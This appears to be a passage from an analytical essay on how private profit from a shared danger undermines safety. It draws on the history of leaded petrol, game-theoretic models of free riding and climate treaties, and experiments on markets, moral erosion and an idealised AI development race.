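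Companies can also produce doubt by controlling what other people publish. GM paid for the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. The first contract, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 GM had gained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and two months later Ethyl asked for and got the right to approve them. The Bureau announced that the danger to the public was remote just after the fifth Bayway worker died. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on industrial lead poisoning, objected that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

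A company's veto over publication can mislead even if every study is sound. If a good study detects a real hazard 80% of the time, a company that commissions three has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one that finds nothing, and it can publish that one alone.

Honest error is a much less likely explanation for what Midgley said about alternatives. In April 1925 he told chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could reduce knocking. Three years earlier he had written that alcohol and benzene did so too, and in an internal memo he had called alcohol "the fuel of the future". Petrol containing 10 to 20% ethyl alcohol worked as well as leaded petrol. Standard Oil itself sold a benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington, and one of its executives privately rated such blends as equal or superior to leaded fuel. Because these alternatives existed, society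 stood to gain only leaded petrol's advantage over the next-best fuel, while Ethyl stood to gain its entire profit.

After the 1925 conference the Surgeon General appointed a committee of medical experts from leading universities. They studied 252 men, comparing drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with others who didn't and with workers in two dusty lead plants. They saw some damage to red blood cells but no clear lead poisoning from the fuel. In January 1926 they reported "no good grounds" for a ban. They also warned that wider use might cause chronic disease that such a short study could not detect, and they urged Congress to pay for more research. The government never followed this up, and Ethyl paid for the later studies, which Kehoe ran.

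Some of the doubt was honest. Doctors could not explain why some people carried lead in their bodies without symptoms, and the president of the American Public Health Association saw nothing in city death statistics to justify a ban. Rob de Jong of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) has since called leaded petrol a huge mistake, but said that those who introduced it may not have realised this. Still, the committee looked for proof of harm, when a sensible planner would have used the average of the plausible estimates. That average would have given some weight to Henderson's prediction that the poisoning would develop too gradually for anyone to notice until nearly every car used the fuel. Because other fuels were on sale, waiting for better evidence would have required little sacrifice.

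Kehoe mistook a population polluted with lead for a normal one, an error that an industry scientist had little reason to look for. He found lead in everybody, concluded that it was natural, and held that it did no harm below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood in adults and 60 in children. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had been measuring lead to work out the age of the Earth, reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) estimates that pre-industrial blood contained 0.016 micrograms per decilitre, one five-thousandth of Kehoe's adult threshold.

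Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper and thought it so wrong that the journal should print it and let others demolish it. If he had privately known that Patterson was right, he would probably have tried to stop publication, so he most likely believed what he said. Others were less scrupulous. Patterson lost research funding, and oil industry figures connected with his university pressed his dean to dismiss him. Herbert Needleman, who linked lead in children's teeth to poor school performance, faced a misconduct inquiry in 1991 that a law firm representing Ethyl had suggested, and which cleared him. Ethyl benefited from motivated belief and deliberate obstruction together for decades, and the sincere believers were probably more useful to the company.

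### How lead left petrol

The scattered people harmed by leaded petrol did win in the end, with unexpected help from GM, the company that had discovered it. Public anger about dirty air led to the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required a 90% cut in three car pollutants other than lead. GM proposed to meet the target with catalytic converters, but lead ruins the platinum inside them. GM no longer owned any of Ethyl by then, and it now needed petrol without lead.

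The Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners in 1973 to reduce lead in stages. Ethyl sued and initially won, but in 1976 the full appeals court upheld the rules. The court held that the agency could act as a precaution, without proof of actual harm, which was close to what Henderson had asked for half a century earlier. By 1986 the lead content of American petrol had fallen by more than 98%. This only partly supports the objection that large groups can beat a concentrated lobby, because the main campaign was about other pollutants and the lobby had already lost its most powerful member.

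Average blood lead in American children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. US health officials now intervene at 3.5. Other countries saw similar falls. In Shanghai, the share of children above 10 micrograms dropped from 57.8% in 1997, when the city began its phase-out, to 25.7% in 1998, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*.

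Estimates of the total harm are less certain than the blood tests, but they are all large. Type Investigations (2000) cites a 1985 government study that put US deaths from lead-related heart disease at up to 5,000 a year before the phase-out. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* summarises work by McFarland and colleagues, who estimate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to childhood exposure, or between two and three points per person. Chen and colleagues calculate that at least half of all people worldwide in the 1970s and 1980s had blood lead levels that would prompt action today.

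In 1996 the World Bank recommended a global phase-out of leaded petrol and estimated that savings on health care alone would be more than ten times the cost of switching. Six years later 117 countries still used it. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) describes a 19-year campaign that overcame resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers and paid for refinery upgrades as well as publicity. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021, almost a century after Clark's warning about lead dust.

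## How a private gain breaks cooperation between several actors

Leaded petrol did most of its harm near the roads where people burned it, so a government that banned it protected its own citizens whatever its neighbours did. Other dangers spread their harm more widely. When several companies or countries contribute to the same risk, private gain can stop all of them from acting, even if each fully understands the risk and wants it gone.

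Suppose that N parties face the same danger and each decides whether to mitigate. Mitigating costs a party c. A party that abstains saves that cost and earns b from the danger, but it also adds d to the probability of a disaster that would cost every party L. A party therefore gains b + c by abstaining and adds dL to its own expected loss. It abstains if

b + c > dL

Its choice also adds dL to the expected loss of every other party. Abstaining therefore harms the group as a whole if

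b + c < NdL

When b + c lies between dL and NdL, every party abstains, and every party ends up worse off than if all had mitigated.

In an example with ten parties, a catastrophe would inflict a loss of L = 100 on each party, and mitigating lowers a party's payoff by c = 1. Each party that abstains raises the probability of catastrophe by d = 2 percentage points, which adds 2 to its own expected loss and 20 to the group's. If all ten mitigate, each has a payoff of −1. The table shows what they actually do as the private gain rises.

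| Private gain (b) | Each party's choice | Chance of disaster | What each party expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | mitigates | 0% | −1 |
| 3 | abstains | 20% | −17 |
| 15 | abstains | 20% | −5 |
| 25 | abstains | 20% | +5 |

When b is 3, a party gains 4 by abstaining and loses 2 from the added risk, so all ten abstain and each expects 3 − 20 = −17. No party can do better by switching alone. A single party that went back to mitigating would lose 1 by doing so, still face an 18% risk from the other nine, and expect −19.

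When the private gain is below 1, everyone mitigates. Between 1 and 19, everyone abstains from mitigating, although all would be better off if everyone mitigated. Above 19, the group as a whole benefits from the gamble, so taking it is not a failure if the ten parties are the only people at risk.

Within the middle range, the smallest gains do the most damage. A gain of 1.5 makes everyone abstain and leaves each party 17.5 worse off than restraint would. A gain of 15 leaves each only 4 worse off, because the profit makes up for most of the added risk. A danger can therefore break cooperation without being very lucrative, as long as the profit plus the cost each party saves exceeds what that party would lose through its own contribution to the risk.

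### Failure without profit

Cooperation can also fail when nobody profits from the danger. If mitigation costs 3 instead of 1 and b is zero, c alone exceeds dL. All ten actors then abstain, and each expects a payoff of −20, compared with −3 if all had mitigated. This is ordinary free riding, and anyone who sees a shared danger go unaddressed should check for it before concluding that profit is the cause.

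Cooperation also becomes harder when the total risk stays at 20% but is divided equally among more parties, because each abstainer adds less. With c at 1, groups of up to 19 cooperate when there is no profit, but only groups of up to 4 do when the profit is 3. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) traces this effect of numbers to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied situations in which many people each choose between two options and every choice affects the others. The middle range has both features that define a prisoner's dilemma, which the paper proves are together necessary and sufficient, among identical parties, for a single equilibrium that is worse for everyone than cooperation.

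Schelling also asked how many people must cooperate to do better than if nobody had, even when the rest free ride. In the example, k mitigators do better if kdL exceeds b + c. When b is 3, three parties are enough, and each expects −15 instead of −17. When b is 15, it takes nine. A higher profit therefore makes it harder to start with a small club. Even a club that benefits its members is unstable unless something binds them. In the club of three, any member could leave and expect −13 instead of −15.

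The best-known account of such failures is *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), in which the ecologist Garrett Hardin describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal receives nearly all of its value, +1, and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, which totals −1. Every herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin's second case is pollution, in which a factory owner's share of the damage is less than the cost of cleaning the waste. The herdsman is tempted mainly by b, the income from overusing the pasture, and the factory owner by c, the saving from not cleaning up. Hardin treats the two calculations as much the same, and they are the same in the inequalities, where only the sum b + c matters. But the remedies can differ, because cheaper filters would solve the factory owner's problem, while the herdsman would still want another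 cow even if restraint took no effort.

Hardin doubted that appeals to conscience would help, because people who respond to them give up income to those who don't and may suspect that others secretly think them simpletons. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and fines. In the example, a fine of more than 2 on each abstainer would restore cooperation, and if it worked, nobody would pay it. Hardin was mainly concerned with population and wanted to end the freedom to have as many children as one liked, but the argument about the pasture doesn't depend on that.

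### Why a bigger catastrophe may not help

In the ten-party example, the severity of the danger alone is a poor predictor of whether the parties will cooperate.

With b at 3, the group benefits from avoiding the disaster once L exceeds 20, but each party mitigates only once L exceeds (b + c)/d, which is 200. Between those values, a worse disaster lowers everyone's payoff without changing what anyone does. At L = 150, all ten still abstain, and each expects a payoff of −27. Just above 200, all ten mitigate, and each gets −1. Cooperation therefore requires an L ten times as large as the level at which the group would want to act, because each party counts only a tenth of the harm it does.

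L may also never become that large, because it is the loss to one party. A disaster that kills twice as many people in other countries need not double L, and a company can lose no more than it owns. The profit may also grow with the danger, since a more powerful technology is often both more lucrative and more destructive. If b + c doubles whenever L does, the party's choice stays the same. A party may also underestimate d, its own contribution to the risk, while accepting that the total risk is large. Formal models of races to build AI depend on the same comparison between what a developer gains by cutting corners and what it adds to its own danger.

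If the loss were infinite, any positive d would outweigh any profit. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, draws this conclusion from Weitzman's argument about fat tails. If the expected loss were infinite, every country would put its economy on a war footing against climate change without waiting for the others. No country has done so, which suggests that governments treat the loss as finite.

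### When everyone is needed

So far each abstainer has added the same small amount of risk. (If the ten risks were independent, the total would be 18.3% instead of 20%, and each extra abstainer would add slightly less than the one before.) Now suppose the danger disappears only if all ten parties mitigate, and even one abstention brings the full 20% risk. This is a *weakest-link* problem, which Hirshleifer distinguished from summation and best-shot problems. A dyke around an island is an example, since the sea comes in at the dyke's lowest point.

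With b at 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. A party that expects the other nine to mitigate would now gain 4 by abstaining but lose 20, so it mitigates, and everyone can reach a payoff of −1 despite the profit. But if even one other party is going to abstain, mitigating achieves nothing, so universal abstention is also an equilibrium.

Profit still matters here, because it raises the amount of trust that cooperation requires. Let r be the probability that all nine others mitigate. A party does better by mitigating if

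r > (b + c)/20

With no profit, r need only exceed 5%, but it must exceed 20% when b is 3 and 80% when b is 15. If the nine decide independently, each must be about 72%, 84% or 98% reliable, respectively.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help AI companies cooperate on safety: trust, large shared gains from cooperation, large shared losses if it fails, little to lose by cooperating when others do not, and little to gain by defecting when others cooperate. A profitable danger directly increases the gain from defecting. In a weakest-link problem, it also makes trust harder to earn, because each party knows what the others give up by cooperating.

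Acting in turn can help in the weakest-link case. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that if each party can see what earlier parties did, the best equilibrium becomes the only one. The last of the ten will mitigate if it sees that the other nine have, so the ninth can rely on the tenth, and so on back to the first. But when efforts add up, acting in turn can make matters worse, because whoever moves first may leave the work to those who follow.

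Barrett's model of climate treaties shows how such an assurance game could arise in nature. Each of N countries chooses its cut in emissions, q, at a cost of q²/2. Every unit cut anywhere is worth 1 to every country, because it slows gradual warming. If total cuts fall short of a threshold Q, a catastrophe costs each country a further X. With these values, Barrett's conditions simplify. Avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group if

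X ≥ (Q/N − N)²/2

and a country that expects the others to do their share will do its own if

X ≥ (Q/N − 1)²/2

With 20 countries and a threshold of 600 units, each country must cut 30 units. The group should avoid the catastrophe if X is at least 50, but each country will keep to its share only if X is at least 420.5. Between those figures, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and a treaty achieves little. In this kind of model, treaties on gradual warming typically keep only three members. Those three cut 3 units each and the other 17 countries cut 1 each, for a total of 26 of the 600 units needed.

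When X is above 420.5, a treaty can secure all 600 units of cuts. It coordinates expectations and can also make leaving unattractive. Suppose that X is 500 and one country withdraws. The other 19 can reduce their combined cuts to about 567, a level at which the country that left prefers to make up the shortfall itself. It would then have to cut 32.6 units, more than the 30 it would have cut as a member.

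In Barrett's model, countries earn nothing from the catastrophe itself. If each country that failed to do its share also gained 100 from the danger, both minimum values of X would rise by 100. A catastrophe of 500 would still be well worth avoiding, but countries would no longer do their share even when they trusted one another.

All this requires everyone to know where the threshold is. Suppose it could lie anywhere between 550 and 650. Ruling out the catastrophe now takes 32.5 units from each country and is worthwhile for the group if X is at least 78. But a country that cuts one unit less raises the probability of disaster by only one percentage point. It saves 31.5, net of the slight extra warming it suffers, and adds X/100 to its expected loss. It therefore makes its full cut only if X is at least about 3,150. (Barrett's table gives 9,923, but his formula for a country's best choice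 implies the lower figure.) Below that, the countries are in the same position as the original ten parties, and each accepts a small added probability of disaster for the sake of the saving.

Uncertainty about the size of the disaster doesn't undermine cooperation in this model, because countries can base their decisions on its average size. The laboratory results in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* are consistent with Barrett's conclusions on both points. Barrett jokes that a doomsday machine set to go off at a known concentration of greenhouse gases would solve the collective action problem. The threat of a great catastrophe secures cooperation when each party can see that its own defection would cause it, but few real dangers are that clear.

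### When one party can act alone

Suppose instead that the problem is best-shot, like deflecting an asteroid, and any one of the ten could remove the whole 20% risk at a cost of 10. Removal is worth 20 to each party, so each would gain by acting alone but would rather somebody else did it. If they decide simultaneously and without talking, and all are equally likely to act, there is an equilibrium with a 46% chance that nobody acts. This is why Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the most free riding in best-shot problems and the least in weakest-link ones, and they found this pattern in their experiments.

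If each party earns g until one of them removes the danger, a g of 5 raises the chance that nobody acts to 64%. When g is above 10, nobody acts, even though at 11 removal would still be worth 80 to the group after its cost. When g is above 20, every party would refuse removal even if it were free, as Isherwell does in *Don't Look Up*.

Real parties differ in what they gain and lose. Varian finds that the party with the highest benefit-to-cost ratio does all the work in a best-shot problem, while the party with the lowest ratio sets the level of protection in a weakest-link problem. The harm a profit does therefore depends heavily on who receives it. If only one party out of ten profits enough to stop cooperating, a weakest-link effort fails, but in a best-shot problem another capable party can step in.

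Suppose that each of the ten has a 10% chance of finding the danger profitable enough to leave alone, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 65%, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. The second figure is far too low, because a discovery that makes a danger valuable to one country often makes it valuable to others, and ten possible rescuers who all want the ore may be little better than one.

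### Paying the one who profits

When only some parties profit, the others may be able to pay them to stop. In the original example, if one party has a private gain of 3 and the other nine have none, the nine mitigate and the tenth abstains. Abstaining gains the tenth party 2 on balance but leaves each of the others 2 worse off, a total loss of 18. Any total payment between 2 and 18 in return for mitigating would therefore leave both sides better off. If each of the nine pays 0.5, the tenth receives 4.5 and ends up 2.5 better off than if it had abstained without payment.

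The payment is itself a public good, so each of the nine would like the others to make it. Paying also rewards anyone who pretends to have a profit to give up, or who creates a new danger and asks for money to remove it. If all ten profit, no unaffected group is left to pay.

The parties can still change their own incentives. Each could deposit 2.5 and get it back only by mitigating. A party that abstained would then gain 4 but lose 4.5, and if all complied, nobody would lose anything by taking part. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes refunds that reward members for cutting emissions, and points out that a treaty has to give countries reasons to join with serious commitments, to stay, and to comply. A deposit can help with staying and complying, but a country may still refuse to pay it.

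Another method is a pledge that takes effect only if all ten parties sign. Each party then expects −17 if it refuses and −1 if it signs, so the pledge creates a threshold of a kind that rarely occurs naturally. This works only if the signatures are binding. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* studies offers to match other countries' cuts and concludes that these offers become "cheap talk" if countries can go back on them. Requiring every signature also lets the party that profits most block the pledge.

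Penalties can make staying out of an agreement less attractive. *Earth stewardship* cites the ozone treaty, whose threat of trade restrictions helped turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. But states find it hard to punish one another, and *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* finds that rewards matter most while few parties are cooperating. Rewards are harder to provide when the danger is profitable, because they have to cover the lost profit as well as the cost of mitigation.

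### Repeated play and Ostrom's commons

Parties that meet again have another reason to cooperate. Suppose that the ten face the same choice every year, would survive any disaster, and value next year's results at δ times this year's. Each mitigates until somebody abstains, and from then on all abstain for good. With b at 3, a party that breaks the arrangement gains 2 in the first year and loses 16 in every year after that. Cooperation holds if

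δ ≥ (b + c − dL)/((N − 1)dL)

This threshold is about 0.11 when b is 3, so even very impatient parties would cooperate. It rises to 0.78 when b is 15, and when b is 19 no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation.

The arrangement depends on everyone noticing who abstained and being able to punish them the next year, which is impossible if the catastrophe kills everyone. Barrett also points out that parties can renegotiate. Abandoning mitigation to punish a cheater would hurt the other nine too, so they have good reason to forgive the cheater, and a party that expects forgiveness has less reason to cooperate.

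The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied how people sharing real resources handle this problem. They read more than 500 case studies and selected those with enough detail to compare, including 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems. None of these cases relied on permanent retaliation, yet 33 of the 44 fishing groups had worked out informal rules about who could fish where, and 18 of the 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well. In Nepal, where the comparison eventually covered 229 irrigation systems, farmer-run systems were in better condition than government systems, grew more food and delivered more water to the fields farthest from the source.

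The arrangements that lasted tended to share several features. Users knew who was entitled to the resource and helped make the rules. They, or people answerable to them, watched for cheating. Penalties started very low and rose for repeat offenders. Most people are willing to cooperate if they see that others do, so small fines may work partly by reassuring the other users. Laboratory groups in *Learning from regulatory failure* also cooperated better when they had some system of enforcement.

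Ostrom's evidence refutes the claim that a commons must end in ruin, but the arithmetic of abstaining still holds. Unlike Hardin's pasture, the successful commons were not open to all, and their users had changed the payoffs. With b at 3, for instance, if monitors catch half of all abstainers, the fine must exceed 4 to deter abstaining on its own. Hardin had allowed for coercion by agreement, though he looked mainly to law and taxation. Ostrom showed that users can often organize this coercion themselves, and that governments imposing rules from outside sometimes do worse.

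She also found that the gloomy predictions hold up fairly well where people don't know one another and cannot communicate, and so cannot develop rules. States and large companies can communicate, but they often cannot inspect one another, exclude an outsider from a shared danger, or survive a few failures and learn from them. The resource's value may also matter. Ashwini Chhatre and Arun Agrawal compared 152 forests under many kinds of management and found that those most likely to regrow had strong local enforcement and low commercial value.

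## What experiments show about trading safety for gain

Valuable forests differ from worthless ones in many ways besides their value, so field studies like Chhatre and Agrawal's cannot easily show that profit itself weakens protection. In a laboratory, researchers can change the risk or the reward and keep everything else the same. But the sums at stake are small, and the "catastrophe" is usually the loss of a small amount of money.

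### Paying to avoid a shared loss

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues had groups of six play a game that simulated preventing climate change. Each player started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not contributed, and the researchers spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the group. Five of the ten groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50% and none at 10%.

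Most of those failures made financial sense. A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps the other €20. If nobody pays anything, each player expects to keep €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. A group facing a 10% risk therefore does better on average by gambling, and a group facing a 50% risk gains nothing on average by paying.

At a 90% risk of loss, paying is clearly better for everyone, and the game is an assurance game. A player who expects the others to give €100 between them should add the last €20, because holding it back leaves an expected €4. Half the groups still failed. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, many groups missed the target by a small margin. This is the worst possible result, because they paid most of the cost of prevention and still faced the risk.

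*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a repeat of the 90% version in which the six players started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. The total was still €240, so the group could reach the target if everyone gave half. Instead, poorer players gave a larger share of their money than richer ones, sometimes twice as large. Richer players had up to three times as much to lose as the poorest, but their contributions did not rise in proportion. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, a later study of the same kind of game, also reports that the poor contributed disproportionately.

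Players in these games knew exactly how much money would keep them safe. Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know. Groups of ten had to reach a threshold that was either known to be 150 units or equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200. The results fit a pattern that *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* finds across several experiments. Groups usually coordinate well when they know the threshold, but when it is uncertain, coordination collapses and catastrophe is almost guaranteed. Even an uncertain threshold, though, produces more cooperation than no threshold.

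*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes an experiment in which groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, even if they came from different cultures. Communication made no difference to the committed free riders.

In all these experiments, reducing the danger cost players money. Players who held back kept money they already had, and nobody earned anything from the danger itself. The results show that cooperation often fails even without such a profit, so we cannot use them to estimate how much a profit would reduce cooperation.

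### Cash against a mouse's life

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech attached a payment to harm in an experiment with 787 participants in Bonn. Some participants watched a video of mice dying in gas, then chose alone between €10 and the life of a laboratory mouse. Others traded in a "bilateral market", where a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. These choices decided whether real mice were killed. Laboratories had no further use for the mice and would have killed them, but the researchers bought and cared for those that participants saved.

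Of the 124 people who chose alone, 57 (46%) took the €10 and let a mouse die. In the bilateral market, 26 of the 36 sellers (72%) accepted €10 or less for a mouse's life at least once in ten rounds. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, 76% of sellers did, and the price of a mouse's life fell sharply. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argue that the "individual" and "market" labels should be swapped. A shopper usually faces a fixed price and decides alone, as in the individual treatment, while bargaining over a fixed sum is more typical of wage talks or diplomacy. They also point out that about the same proportion of mice died in both settings, 45.9% when people chose alone and 47.7% in the bilateral market.

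Falk and Szech had replied that, if bargaining changed nobody's values, only 21% of pairs should have traded, because both people would need to be among the 46% willing to accept €10. Breyer and Weimann rightly object that someone who would settle for €4 can also trade with someone who wants €16. If buyers and sellers have the same values as people choosing alone, at least 21% of pairs could agree, but up to 71% might, because a deal needs only one person willing to take €10 or less. In the experiment, 47.7% of pairs traded, which is well inside that range, so the number of dead mice does not show whether bargaining changed anyone's values.

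A more serious problem is that people chose once when alone but ten times in the market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of the market from the effect of repeated choice in an experiment with 666 participants. Participants who took the money, up to 20 Swiss francs, cancelled a 60-franc donation towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. The table shows how many people would take 10 francs or less at least once.

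| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing without a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition had a much larger effect than the market, which had almost none. Part of repetition's effect comes from the measure, which records each person's lowest price in any round, so ten rounds give ten chances to lapse. Using each person's median price instead lowers the ten-round figures to about 57%, still higher than for a single choice.

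About 60% of those who chose repeatedly without a market changed their price at least once. In their most generous round, 42% of these people would take 10 francs or less, almost the same share as in the single-choice group, but 89% would in their least generous round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat a good deed in one round as permission for a selfish one in another. Participants also knew that only one of the ten rounds would count, which made each selfish choice less likely to matter.

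When a single lapse can cause a disaster, the relevant price is the lowest one at which someone will accept the risk, because a company that turns down a risky product nine times may still release it the tenth.

### "If I do not, someone else will"

Falk also offered an explanation for his results that has held up better than the general claim about markets. In a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), he says that traders can excuse themselves by thinking that if they refuse, someone else will make the deal. Economists call this the *replacement excuse*. Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 both used it when they argued that if Britain stopped selling arms, another country would sell them instead.

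A party that would be replaced adds nothing to the risk, so in the terms of the previous section, its d is zero and any profit exceeds dL.

*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) is the strongest test of this. Each market had five buyers and five sellers, and every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The first trades earned the buyer and seller up to €3.80 between them, but the last earned only €0.20. A planner who counted the donations would stop after 40% of the possible trades, because the rest earn less than the €1.50 donation they cancel.

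The researchers then varied how much of the market one person could supply. In two of the markets, anyone who refused to trade reduced total trading. In the third, any trader could take over everyone else's trades, so one person's refusal might not reduce it. Each version had 100 participants.

| Most units one person could trade | Share of possible trades made | People who tried to trade for a joint profit of €0.20 |
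|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 75.5% | 16% |
| 3 of 15 | 78.3% | 32% |
| 15 of 15 | 99% | 83% |

When people could replace one another, the markets behaved almost exactly as if nobody cared about the vaccines. This did not seem to depend on a few unscrupulous people doing most of the trading. When the researchers formed groups from people with middling scruples, the groups still made 99.8% of the possible trades, and in the original groups, 72% of the more scrupulous half tried to trade even the least profitable units.

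Ziegler and colleagues also changed people's expectations of one another by showing them how many people had traded in an earlier session. Those shown a session with few trades expected 3.7 fewer of the other nine people to trade than those shown a session with many. Among people who moved first, those shown the session with few trades were also 26 percentage points less likely to trade. This is good evidence that expecting to be replaced causes people to trade. A separate question about how likely it was that a trade depended on them gave less consistent results, perhaps because it was hard to answer while trading.

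The same experiment left the dispute about markets unresolved. Over four rounds, 89% of people in the one-unit markets cancelled a donation for €1.50 or less at least once, compared with 59% of those who chose alone. Competition therefore seems to have had some effect beyond repetition, even where people could not fully replace one another.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, found a similar effect without a market. They put people in groups of eight and killed eight mice if at least one member chose the money. More people chose the money in these groups than when each person decided alone whether one mouse would be killed. In an earlier version of the study, Falk and Szech reported that the effect grew when people played a second time.

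The excuse that others will trade anyway is often accurate. If each of the other seven members takes the money with a probability of 46%, as in the original mouse experiment, the chance that all seven refuse is only 1.3%, so one more refusal saves about a tenth of a mouse on average. Someone who cares only about consequences has little reason to refuse. But all eight can reason this way. Expecting the others to trade makes each more likely to trade, and together they kill eight mice that they could have saved.

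In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) cautiously conclude that a clear norm against an action may stop people from using the excuse to justify it. The vaccine markets suggest that such norms offer weak protection. Of the 1,022 people in all versions of that experiment, 841 rated taking €1 instead of making the donation as socially inappropriate. People who had just traded in the third market disapproved about as strongly as those from the other two, even though they had made nearly all the possible trades.

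### A race with a prize for taking risks

In the mouse and vaccine experiments, participants could profit from harm to outsiders. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) made it profitable for players to risk a danger that threatened the players themselves. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology, and 340 people completed the experiment.

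In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They earned 1 point each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead when the race ended won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. A winner who had always chosen unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the treatment, and one who had chosen unsafe half the time had half that chance.

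In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose safe earn 59 points each. Two who always choose unsafe expect 61 points each when the maximum risk is 10%, but 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. Unsafe development is therefore a reasonable gamble in the first case and a collective action problem in the other two. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, a player who chooses unsafe just once against an opponent who always chooses safe wins the race with only a 10% chance of a setback, and raises their expected payoff from 59 points to 99.

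The size of that temptation may explain why the risk made so little difference. After the first round, people chose unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. (One caption in the paper reverses this order, but the paper's averages and regressions support the order given here.) Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They added the 10% treatment after seeing the first results. People's willingness to take risks in a separate gamble did not predict their choices.

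When the researchers looked for other patterns in the data, the clearest was that people tended to choose unsafe after their opponent had done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high in one of the simpler regressions. Even this link was only borderline significant in the type of regression they had planned in advance. The evidence is weaker still for the idea in the paper's title, that being behind leads people to take more risks. Players who were behind chose unsafe more often mainly when both players had chosen safe in the previous round, and this result was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. The idea is plausible, since people in earlier contest experiments often took more risks when they were unlikely to win, but this experiment adds only a little support for it.

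Researchers have also had AI language models play this kind of race. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the models differed in how they responded to risk, to their opponents and to being ahead or behind. Some could repeat the rules correctly but lost track of the state of the race. The paper describes its findings as exploratory. For now, such models are a poor substitute for human players, and an even poorer one for the companies they are supposed to represent.

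### How far the results carry over

The participants were mostly young and the stakes were small. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Markets versus Morals* describes Falk and Szech's participants as students. Those in the leprosy experiment were also students, and the average age in the vaccine markets was 21. The race experiment drew on a wider group, with an average age of 28, and 44% of its participants were from South Africa. Ziegler and colleagues also mention a large market experiment with non-students, in which traders preferred to make their choices depend on what others did, so the tendency to follow others is probably not limited to students.

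The percentages are much less likely to carry over. Someone who saves a mouse gives up only €10, while a chief executive who gives up a profitable product may lose their job. Real harms are also far larger than a cancelled donation, and nobody knows how people's choices change when both the gain and the harm are a million times larger.

Companies may also have fewer scruples than a random group of students, because they can choose their employees. An experiment cited by Ziegler and colleagues found that morally questionable work paid a premium and attracted people who minded it less. But companies and states have reputations, lawyers and regulators, and unlike the anonymous traders, they can sign binding agreements.

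The excuse that someone else would do it anyway is weaker where few companies or states can do the dangerous thing. In the vaccine markets, traders still showed some restraint when each controlled a fifth of one side of the market and nobody could take over that share. A company that claims it would be replaced should therefore be able to say who would replace it, and how soon.

None of these experiments combines a private profit from a danger with a disaster that everyone shares, which is the case that matters most for a profitable hazard. A small change to Milinski's game would combine them. Suppose that the risk is 90%, the other five players each give €20, and the sixth receives a bonus for giving nothing. If the sixth player keeps the bonus even after a catastrophe, any bonus above €16 makes giving nothing more profitable on average. If the catastrophe wipes out the bonus too, the bonus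 would have to exceed €160. In theory, then, a profit that survives the disaster needs to be only a tenth as large to break cooperation, and an experiment could test whether real players respond this way.

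## States that gain from a shared danger: Arctic ice and the ozone layer

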